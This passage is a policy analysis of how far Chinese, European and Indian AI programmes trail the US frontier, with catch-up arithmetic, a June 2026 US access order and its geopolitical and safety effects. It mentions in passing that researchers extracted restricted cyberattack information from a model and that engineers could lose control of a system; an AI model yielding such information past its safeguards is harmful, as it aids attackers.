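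A private test is harder to prepare for. Developers can train on problems that resemble a public test, sometimes by accident, because questions and answers circulate on the web. Z.ai judged GLM-5.2 to be between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at programming, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. *How far behind are open models?* compares separate sets of public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open-weight and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often rent open-weight models from hosting companies, which may run them badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first reproducing two of Z.ai's published results.

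The gap looks smaller still when measured by user votes. In the Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one, Anthropic's best model was 54 points ahead of Alibaba's in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). On the usual chess-style scale, that lead means users would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time. Most people ask questions that both models can handle, so the votes are a poor measure of performance on the hardest tasks. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) based its headline on a 2.7% gap in the same Stanford report.

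The gap between models can be much larger in a single field, such as cybersecurity, than it is on average. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The two institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the results measure what the American labs have built, and an ordinary foreign customer would get less from the same models.

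Even so, the lag in cybersecurity had been shrinking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months is near the upper end of the four-to-seven-month range.

Calculating the lag from public release dates is another source of error, because it leaves out the time when labs can use a model internally before release. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and more than three months before the public could use Fable 5. Chinese labs may hold models back too, but scaling01 thinks American labs spend longer on safety testing, perhaps by a month.

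A lag can be measured backwards, as the time since American labs released a comparable model, or forwards, as the time needed to match today's best model. Kimi K3 matched what American labs had released about five months before, but that does not mean Moonshot will match today's best model in five months. On scaling01's projections, Moonshot and Z.ai will need nearly nine months from April 2026, until the end of December, to reach the level of Mythos Preview. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, similarly puts the Chinese lag at up to nine months and attributes it to export controls, Chinese chips that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation.

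The best Chinese models probably trail the frontier by five to eight months on general tasks, and by more on the hardest software and security work. The best European and Indian models are probably around a year behind or more.

### Reaching today's frontier

A programme with a fixed budget can reach today's frontier by waiting, because better methods and cheaper chips make a given level of capability less expensive to train each year. The waiting time is:

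years = ln(cost ÷ budget) ÷ ln(yearly fall in training cost)

Suppose a model costs ten times a programme's budget and training costs fall by a factor of three each year. The programme could afford the model after ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1, years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

A threefold annual fall is close to the 2.8-fold estimated by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They found that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a fall of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's better-known figure of 13-fold a year is unsuitable here because it concerns the cost of getting a given benchmark score from a finished model.

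A strong follower can apparently reduce the training compute needed to match a given model by much more than threefold a year. CAISI found DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026, roughly level with GPT-5, released in August 2025. DeepSeek used about a seventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute, and a sevenfold saving in eight months is equivalent to about 18-fold a year. That rate is best treated as an optimistic case, because it comes from a single comparison, Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative, and distillation may have helped DeepSeek.

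The next table is based on the assumptions that a frontier training run today takes 10^27 FLOP and that each programme puts all its computing into one run. For Mistral, that means using its 13,800 new chips for 100 days.

| Programme | Largest possible run (FLOP) | Shortfall | Years if costs fall 3-fold | Years if costs fall 18-fold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EFAI | 1.4 × 10^26 | 7-fold | 1.8 | 0.7 |
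| Mistral | 1.2 × 10^26 | 8-fold | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| IndiaAI Mission | 1.3 × 10^25 | 75-fold | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| EUROPA | 1.2 × 10^25 | 83-fold | 4.0 | 1.5 |

If experiments leave only 9.6–22.6% of the computing power for the final run, the wait grows by 1.4 to 2.1 years in the threefold case and 0.5 to 0.8 years in the 18-fold case. EFAI would then match the late-2026 frontier between early 2028 and late 2030.

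A ministry satisfied with the best AI capability of 2026 could get it from a European developer by about the end of the decade without more spending. But it could get the same capability sooner by downloading an open-weight model, so waiting for the European model is worthwhile only if domestic training has value of its own.

### Drawing level with a moving leader

Catching a leader that keeps improving is much harder. The time depends on how much faster the follower grows:

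years = ln(leader's lead) ÷ ln(follower's growth ÷ leader's growth)

Suppose, again as an illustration, that the leader uses 30 times as much training compute as the follower. If the follower's compute grows tenfold a year and the leader's fourfold, the follower catches up in about 3.7 years (ln 30 ÷ ln 2.5).

With real figures, the formula usually implies that the follower never catches up. DeepSeek used about a hundredth of 10^27 FLOP to pretrain V4-Pro, and the compute used in its largest run has grown only about 2.2-fold a year since V3, against about fivefold at the frontier. The formula has no positive solution when the follower grows more slowly, and at these rates the American lead in training compute would more than double every year. To draw level in five years, DeepSeek would have to increase its training compute about 12.6-fold each year.

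The European and Indian plans also fall short. Mistral wants to grow from 44 megawatts to a gigawatt by 2030, or about 2.2-fold a year over four years. Newer chips do more work per watt, but probably not enough to make up the difference. India's allocation for its AI mission rose by only a quarter in 2026–27, far less than the yearly rise in the cost of a leading training run.

China's position looks better on capability. scaling01 estimates that Kimi K3 scores 155.5 on Epoch AI's index, 4.5 points below Fable 5. Moonshot has been improving by 13.8 points a year and Z.ai by 16.2, compared with 14 for the frontier as a whole. If the best Chinese lab kept up Z.ai's rate, it would gain 2.2 points a year on the frontier and close the gap in about two years. The gap would grow if Anthropic kept up its recent rate of 18 points a year. On the Artificial Analysis index, the same trends would put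 Chinese models ahead in late 2027, so a Chinese lab might lead a popular ranking well before it led in general capability.

The Chinese labs stay only months behind the leaders, with a small fraction of their computing power, because good methods spread quickly. This helps a follower keep the gap constant, but it helps less with overtaking, since a follower cannot copy what the leader has not yet invented.

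### What could change the pace

AI that does AI research could give the leaders a growing advantage. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote in a 2026 update that agentic coding had progressed faster than it expected. One of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had assumed that an AI would need to reliably complete tasks that take a person three years before it could take over programming from people. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he cut that requirement to one year.

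If methods normally improve threefold a year, and automated research doubles the speed of improvement at the leading labs only, those labs' methods would improve ninefold a year. Their lead in methods would triple every year, even if followers had as many chips. But followers have far fewer chips, which automated researchers need both to run and to test their ideas.

But followers will have research tools too. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 matches Fable 5 at writing the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. Researchers need such programs to test each new design at a reasonable speed. Anyone can download open-weight models, so a lab in Bengaluru or Paris can also use a tool like this. The leaders' advantage depends on how much better their unreleased models are, and outsiders have little evidence about that.

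Distillation, by contrast, can speed up Chinese labs. scaling01 finds that measured progress at the two fastest-growing Chinese labs has outpaced American progress since the autumn of 2025, and offers distillation as one explanation. Other explanations are that imitation is easier than invention, that the labs train for popular tests, or that these two were lucky. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. This is plausible because American models usually refuse requests for exploits and so provide few examples to copy. If American labs became better at blocking distillation, Chinese progress would probably slow, though nobody outside the labs can say by how much.

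Open-weight releases matter most to Europe and India. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three in their October 2025 estimate. The average gap was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's usual rate. Whether the lag is four months or seven, an Indian lab that adapts the best open-weight model starts much closer to the frontier than Sarvam did with a model trained from scratch.

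That route depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights. They have a practical reason to while chips are scarce. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) argues in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other companies serve the model on their own machines. A lab with plenty of chips would have less reason to give its best model away.

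Chips hold China's labs back more than power does, because the country added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, mostly solar and wind. In Europe, connecting a data centre to the grid and constructing the building can take longer than getting the chips. Experienced staff can relocate faster than a country can secure any of these. Mistral's three founders gave France a competitive lab within months, and a handful of similar researchers returning from American companies would help India or Italy more than a modest increase in GPU-hours. But people with that experience will want a large cluster, so salaries alone seldom attract them.

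### What an American slowdown would change

The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its American competitors have not stopped.

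A six-week pause would matter somewhat more if every leading American lab stopped improving its models at the same time. The frontier advances 14 points a year, so the pause would reduce progress by about 1.6 points, roughly a third of the gap between Kimi K3 and Fable 5. Training compute grows by about 20% in six weeks, which is small compared with a hundredfold lead. European and Indian programmes would gain almost nothing, because their own timetables slip by more than six weeks.

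With a longer halt, Chinese labs could probably match the capability of the best released American models within a year. Catching up in training compute would take much longer. Even if American training runs stopped growing, DeepSeek would need almost six years at its past rate to reach 10^27 FLOP. Followers would also have no newer American models to learn from, so they might advance more slowly than they do now.

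scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 looked so close to the American models in July partly because American labs were holding back stronger ones. With Anthropic's general releases now paused, the lag measured from released models could shrink while the real lag stays the same or grows. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This directly slows automated research, but two weeks is short compared with the Chinese lag.

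In July 2026, six authors at the AI Futures Project proposed a much longer slowdown, which would delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making labs more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). This would give EFAI and the IndiaAI Mission the time they lack, and the plan explicitly favours having more countries at the frontier. It would work only if Chinese labs slowed down too. If only American labs did, China would benefit first because it is closest behind.

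The US government might struggle to impose a slowdown under existing law. The AI Futures Project notes that no American statute explicitly covers frontier training runs, the allocation of computing power or limits on capability. The president could try emergency economic powers, which the Supreme Court has recently read narrowly, or the Defense Production Act, which nobody has used to control the pace of a technology. Without a new law, a slowdown would depend mostly on companies volunteering, and each would have to accept that a competitor might overtake it.

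## Whether access restrictions change national decisions

Many commentators expected the American order of June 2026 to push other governments into building their own models. *Open platforms beat power plays*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that both the order and Anthropic's limits on using Fable 5 to develop competing models are speeding up efforts by companies and states to secure AI "that no one else can terminate".

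If access restrictions change national decisions, governments should have done something after 12 June that they were not already planning. The possible signs are new speeches, new funding and new computing capacity in operation. Funding and operating capacity are much better evidence than speeches, because giving a speech requires little commitment from a politician.

### Commitments made before the order

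China started its national AI programme before the United States restricted Chinese access to AI chips. The State Council published a plan in July 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the Beijing Academy of AI opened in 2018, four years before the chip controls of October 2022. France's public investment bank bought its first Mistral shares in June 2023, when no American restriction affected France.

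India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, and the IT ministry invited proposals for Indian models on 30 January 2025. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, announced 17 days before the call for proposals, may have influenced it, since the rule would have capped India's chip imports. But DeepSeek had released R1 ten days before the call, and a cheap, capable model from a lab short of chips was at least as good a reason for India to try building its own.

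Most of Europe's plans date from 2025. In February of that year, the European Commission set out to mobilise €200 billion (*EU launches InvestAI initiative*, 2025), and €109 billion for infrastructure projects in France was announced (Science Business, *France leads push for widespread adoption of European AI*). On 3 December, the German innovation agency SPRIND announced a programme to create frontier labs. It warned in *Leapfrogging our way to European sovereignty in AI* (2025) that Europe would deepen its strategic dependence if it trained no models of its own. TechCentral.ie reported the programme's €125 million budget on 25 May 2026, 18 days before the order (*Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort*, 2026).

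Planning for EFAI, the joint European lab, also began in 2025. The European Commission announced a "European Frontier AI Initiative" in October 2025 and launched it at a summit in Berlin that November, according to its *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*. By 13 January 2026, 30 researchers backed the planned lab, which was due to launch in late March, according to *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

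EFAI is almost certainly this project under a new name, because the sponsors and research aims both match. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists world models among the project's early priorities, and the French presidency announced EFAI as a lab that would go beyond language models.

Some Europeans already feared being cut off before the June order confirmed that fear, so the order's separate effect is harder to detect. Ahead of the planned launch in early 2026, CFG had listed "service restrictions" among the dangers of depending on American or Chinese providers.

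### What followed the order

| Programme | First commitment | New speeches or steps after 12 June 2026 | New money after 12 June 2026 | New computing running because of the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs | National plan, 2017 | None tied to the order | DeepSeek's funding rounds, largely private | None known |
| Mistral | June 2023 | Macron's call for a gigawatt of computing | €3 billion funding round | None known |
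| IndiaAI Mission | March 2024 | Calls for sovereign AI from 13 June | A reported ₹20,000 crore fund, not confirmed | None known |
| EU gigafactories | February 2025 | Formal call on 30 July | None clearly new | None |
| EFAI | October 2025 | Launch on 2 December | €800 million from private partners | None before 2027 |
| EUROPA | February 2026 | Winner announced on 19 June | None known | None known |

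The speeches are similar to earlier ones. In December 2026 Macron told Europeans they had "no other choice" but to accelerate. Science Business reported that he had told them in November 2025 to "stop being naïve" and support European AI.

Timing alone is poor evidence that Washington's order prompted a European announcement. Between October 2025 and May 2026 Europe made at least six announcements: the Frontier AI Initiative, a planned French and German partnership with Mistral and SAP, SPRIND's programme, an agreement with the European Investment Bank on gigafactories, the competition that EUROPA won, and SPRIND's €125 million. At that rate, a new one was likely within weeks even without the order.

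Two large projects also started later than planned. In December 2025 the Commission expected to open the gigafactory call in January or February, according to Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’ reality*, but it did not open the call until 30 July. EFAI launched more than eight months after its planned March date. The order did not visibly speed up either project, though it may have prevented longer delays.

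EFAI's growing membership is the best candidate for an effect of access restrictions in Europe. When the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) met on 17 July, the project had two member states, and ministers expected a third before the end of the summer. By December it had seven. However, the council's section on digital policy does not mention the order. France and Germany also needed another partner because EFAI is due to become a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), which requires at least three member states.

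Some of the money for EFAI is new, and some is only promised. The Élysée names the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chip designer AMD among the private partners. It also gives the 100 million GPU-hours a year that Le Fil IA reported, for five years, but says the participating countries are only "planning" to provide them. The €10 billion industrial AI package that Krempl reported in September is even weaker evidence that access restrictions change national decisions, because France and Germany were already promising in July to advance it, and 19 governments could hardly have put it together in three months.

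It is too early to expect new computing capacity, since a large data centre takes about two years to build. Budgets can change faster, but India's AI mission still had its original budget in November. The first major European test is the EU budget for 2028–2034, which France and Germany want to finish negotiating by the end of 2026.

### Losing models and losing chips

Losing access to either models or chips gives a government a stronger reason to build its own frontier model. The reason is equally strong in both cases, but a government that loses chip access no longer has the means to train one.

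France and India did not lose access to Nvidia chips in June, so either government could have responded by ordering hardware for a large training programme the next day. China has faced chip restrictions since October 2022. Its labs had money and skilled staff, but the compute used in DeepSeek's largest known training runs grew less than half as fast each year as compute at the frontier.

Chip controls did change China's spending by encouraging it to build chip factories, which may eventually replace the supply its AI labs lost. In May 2024 the government set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two phases combined. That is nearly six times the capital of the national AI fund it created in January 2025.

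The distinction has limits, because a leading model also helps build the next one. Engineers use it to write code, and some labs train on its answers. A country can also have access to chips but lack other things it needs to build a model. In India, for example, many of the GPUs that the IndiaAI Mission had assigned to users were idle at its last count. India needed more teams able to use the chips, which the order did not create.

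The AI Diffusion Rule offers another check because it would have exempted ten EU countries from its limits on chip imports and capped the other 17. If the threat of losing chips made governments build, the capped countries should have been keener to join EFAI, but its founders were five exempted countries and only two capped ones. Wealth probably explains part of this, since most of the largest economies were exempt. *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, calls the EU's reaction to the rule "muted".

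The same article reports that Trump later threatened chip restrictions to press the EU to weaken its digital rules. A government that depends on American chips may therefore make concessions to keep them instead of starting to build alternatives. The threat is credible because Europe has no replacement for Nvidia, although it can replace an American model with a slightly weaker one.

### Why 18 days can matter

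The controls lasted only from 12 to 30 June, so the damage they did would not by itself justify building a data centre. They could still affect decisions by changing what officials expect. A ministry that could treat the sudden loss of an American model as a remote possibility before June has now seen it happen without warning on a Friday evening.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an 18-day cut-off would cost a public service €50 million and a backup system costs €2 million a year. If officials put the risk of a cut-off at 1% a year, the expected loss is €0.5 million a year, less than the cost of the backup. If they raise their estimate to 10%, the expected loss is €5 million a year and the backup becomes worth buying. A higher risk can therefore justify a backup without justifying a frontier model, since even a hundred such services would face a combined expected loss of only €500 million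 a year, much less than a leading lab spends on computing.

An earlier American order against a Chinese company suggests that a temporary cut-off can have lasting effects. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a telecom equipment maker, which soon had to halt its main operations. The department lifted the ban in July after ZTE agreed to pay a large fine. In October 2019 China set up the second phase of its chip fund, about 50% larger than the first. ZTE's experience was only one of the reasons for the new phase, because the United States had also restricted sales to Huawei in May 2019 and left those limits in place.

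The reversal could also reassure officials. Washington backed down in less than three weeks, and a government that expects it to do so again has less reason to spend. However, no court ruled on the order, so the Commerce Department can repeat it. Fear of losing access also outlasted the controls. Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026), an opinion article, appeared on 30 June, the day the department withdrew them.

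### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term "weaponized interdependence" in a 2019 article in *International Security*. They observe that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal power over a hub, and institutions able to use that power, can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access to it (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system for international banking, which cut off Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

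The June order fits the chokepoint effect well in one respect. American companies run the leading models, and the Commerce Department only had to send one of them a letter to cut off users in every country. The government had jurisdiction and an agency experienced in issuing such orders, even if its legal grounds were doubtful.

The case fits Farrell and Newman's account less well in other respects. Coercion normally comes with a demand, but Washington asked nothing of France or India in return for access. According to IDC's *Anthropic, Trump, and Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that researchers had extracted restricted information about cyberattacks. Americans lost access to the models too, and other models could do the tasks that had alarmed officials. A hub is a weak chokepoint if users have good substitutes, so chips are a much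 better chokepoint than models. Trump's reported use of chip exports to press the EU on its digital rules is closer to their account.

The panopticon effect is a possible risk with hosted models because the provider handles every prompt. The record of the June affair does not show that the US government used Anthropic to monitor foreign customers.

Farrell and Newman expected states to look for ways around a hub once they saw how others could use it against them. Europe's 2025 initiatives support this, and show that fear of such use can be enough to make states act. Just over six months before the order, France and Germany cited dependence on "a limited number of international providers" in a note on the Berlin summit (Council of the European Union, *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty*, 2025). But the theory is little help in predicting whether a threatened government will build a model,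 buy from someone else or just complain.

*The Chokepoint Trap*, a November 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* by Farrell, Newman and Yeling Tan, warns in its subtitle that the search for economic security will end in "geopolitical calamity". That is a reason for caution about the popular European idea of answering American chokepoints with European ones.

### Responses other than building

The oral assurance India received from Washington shows both the appeal and the weakness of bargaining for access. India gave up very little for it, but the United States can drop it at will. European governments have been wary of closer ties on American terms, as Euronews reported in November in *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). In *Tech tightrope. Elements for a positive transatlantic agenda*, Blockmans (2026) still looks for a way for the EU to gain technological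 sovereignty in cooperation with Washington. *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, from the American research institute RAND, calls European doubts about dependence a "legitimate response to accumulated asymmetry".

Chinese open-weight models are the quickest replacement for American ones. Downloaded copies keep working, but new versions may become harder to get. *Europe Needs An AI Strategy*, published by Kilo, a company that sells programming tools, cites a Reuters report of 7 July that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The limits could cover open models as well as closed ones, possibly starting with future releases. If China imposed these limits, countries that had switched to Chinese models after the June order would have fewer alternatives.

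Using several suppliers helps only if the same event cannot stop them all. Suppose a ministry has contracts with two developers, and each has a 5% chance of cutting it off in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that both do so in the same year is 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). If both developers are American and the risk is a US government order covering both, the chance is still 5%. A ministry that wants protection against such an order needs a supplier in another country or a model on its own machines.

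The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* favours this kind of flexibility and argues that sovereignty is "not about ownership, but about leverage and choice". An expert quoted by the German broadcaster DW says a sovereign country also needs substantial capabilities of its own. Without any, it has less to bargain with and may struggle to judge what it is buying.

Europe's strongest source of leverage is ASML, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government licenses their export, so it could refuse machines or spare parts to factories that supply Nvidia. Refusing new machines would take years to affect chip output, but withholding maintenance would affect it sooner. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, would probably be harmed first. The machines also contain American components, so Washington could retaliate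 against ASML.

RAND considers the existing controls on ASML's sales to China necessary, but notes that they put pressure on the revenue that pays for research. Another restriction would add to that pressure, even if it achieved its aim. RAND Europe judges in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* that Europe has only limited leverage in AI as a whole. Threatening to restrict ASML's sales is therefore more useful for deterring Washington than restricting them regularly would be.

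### The expert strategy for Europe

The most detailed argument for securing access instead of building is *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, published in September 2026. Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts, and Daniel Privitera of the Berlin think tank KIRA Center started the project. Its senior council includes the economists Philippe Aghion and Daron Acemoglu, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager. No company, government or EU institution funded or commissioned it. The contributors started writing in May, a month before the order. Not all of them endorse every part.

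The contributors consider guaranteed access to frontier AI crucial if the technology transforms society within a few years. Europe could train its own models, but they concentrate on securing access to foreign ones because of the "extremely high costs" of a successful European project. *Evropa a špičková AI* (Nič, 2026), a Czech summary of the strategy, gives their estimate as about €800 billion for the first three years. That is roughly €270 billion a year, more than the EU's annual budget. The estimate is far above the cost of a single training run, presumably because staying at the frontier requires data centres and several generations of models.

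They also argue that a half-hearted attempt would probably be the worst option, because Europe would pay billions for a model that customers did not want and would still need an American one. Nič cites their figure that the market pays a hundred times as much for access to American frontier models as for those of a European "fast follower". Governments may value a weaker model as insurance even if customers don't, so the price difference is a stronger argument against a commercial race than against a small public programme.

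The strategy proposes "compute for access" instead of a race. American and Chinese companies need places to build data centres quickly. France, Scandinavia and Iberia have cheap electricity, and Germany and Poland have old industrial sites with existing grid connections. A host country would offer land, power and fast permits. In return, the company would guarantee European customers the same access as its domestic customers, including to restricted programmes such as Project Glasswing.

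The data centre would make the promise easier to enforce. If the company broke the contract, it could lose its favourable electricity supply or, in an extreme case, control of the chips. A company with tens of billions of euros invested in Europe would also have a strong reason to lobby Washington against a cut-off.

But the contract would bind the company, not the US government. In June, Anthropic had to stop serving its foreign customers although it wanted to continue. If that happened again under the contract, European officials would have to decide whether to punish a company for obeying its own country's law. Trading compute for access gives the US government more reason not to order a cutoff, but it cannot provide the guaranteed access that the contributors say Europe needs.

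Some European researchers think such deals could make dependence worse. A report with Nick Moës as lead author warns that Europe's most serious dependencies may arrive "as gifts", according to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*. Data centres and access agreements look beneficial at first, but can gradually reduce a country's ability to decide for itself. Hosting data centres also uses land and electricity that European developers want. Mistral, for example, has complained about American buyers of French power. If countries negotiate separately, a company can choose the one that asks for least.

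In addition to hosting, the strategy calls for raising Europe's share of the world's AI computing from about 5% to 15% by 2030 and for a group of willing states to use chokepoints such as ASML, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*. To triple its share in four years, Europe would need an annual growth factor about 1.3 times the world's (the fourth root of three). If world capacity doubled every year, Europe's would have to grow about 2.6-fold each year.

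The European Commission has received some similar advice. At a forum in April 2026, more than 100 experts recommended both building European capabilities and securing access through trusted partners and economic leverage. The Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026) summarises their view that weaker models are "an imperfect substitute" for frontier ones. The forum met after Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected partners, but seven weeks before the order. It is doubtful that governments will act on either document, given their record. The Tony Blair Institute reports that Europe has carried out only 11% of the nearly 400 recommendations in Mario Draghi's report on its competitiveness.

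### The effect on safety

Supporters argue that access restrictions keep dangerous capabilities in fewer hands. Each additional lab with a model like Mythos 5 is another place where a criminal could steal the weights, an employee could misuse them or engineers could lose control of the system. If each lab had a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one accident in a given year would be 9.6% with five labs (1 − 0.98^5) and 14.9% with eight. Fewer labs would also find it easier to agree on common safety rules.

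Restrictions can also give defenders time. In the American and British tests, the best American models were much better than Kimi K3 at writing exploits. If only trusted users have the best models for a few months, those users can repair software before attackers have an equally good tool, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing.

Opponents reply that restrictions spread risky development to more states. A government that no longer trusts American suppliers may fund a lab that starts behind and feels pressure to skip safety tests. The country's companies may also switch to open-weight models, even though users can remove the safeguards and developers cannot withdraw the models after release. Restrictions can also lock out people who work on safety. The June order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute from the models it was evaluating.

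No government is known to have started a frontier programme in response to the June order, so there is little evidence so far that it has spread frontier development. Its safety benefit also looks small, since several other models could reproduce the findings that prompted it. Chip controls have had a clearer effect. They have slowed DeepSeek's training, which supports the argument for limiting frontier AI to fewer developers, but they have also driven investment in Chinese chips, which the US will find harder to control.

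A new programme does not have to increase the danger. A lab that tests and explains models adds less risk than one that tries to match Mythos 5 at hacking. CFG wanted the European lab to work on making models more reliable, and the Franco-German Ministerial Council agreed in July on closer cooperation between the two countries' AI safety institutes.

Both sides could accept a narrower restriction. If a model is too dangerous for general release, its developer can give it to vetted defenders in allied countries on the same terms as American ones, and offer everyone else a version with stronger safeguards. Few people would have access to the most dangerous capabilities, and allied governments would have less reason to build their own models. The June order instead treated a French cybersecurity agency like an unknown foreign customer.
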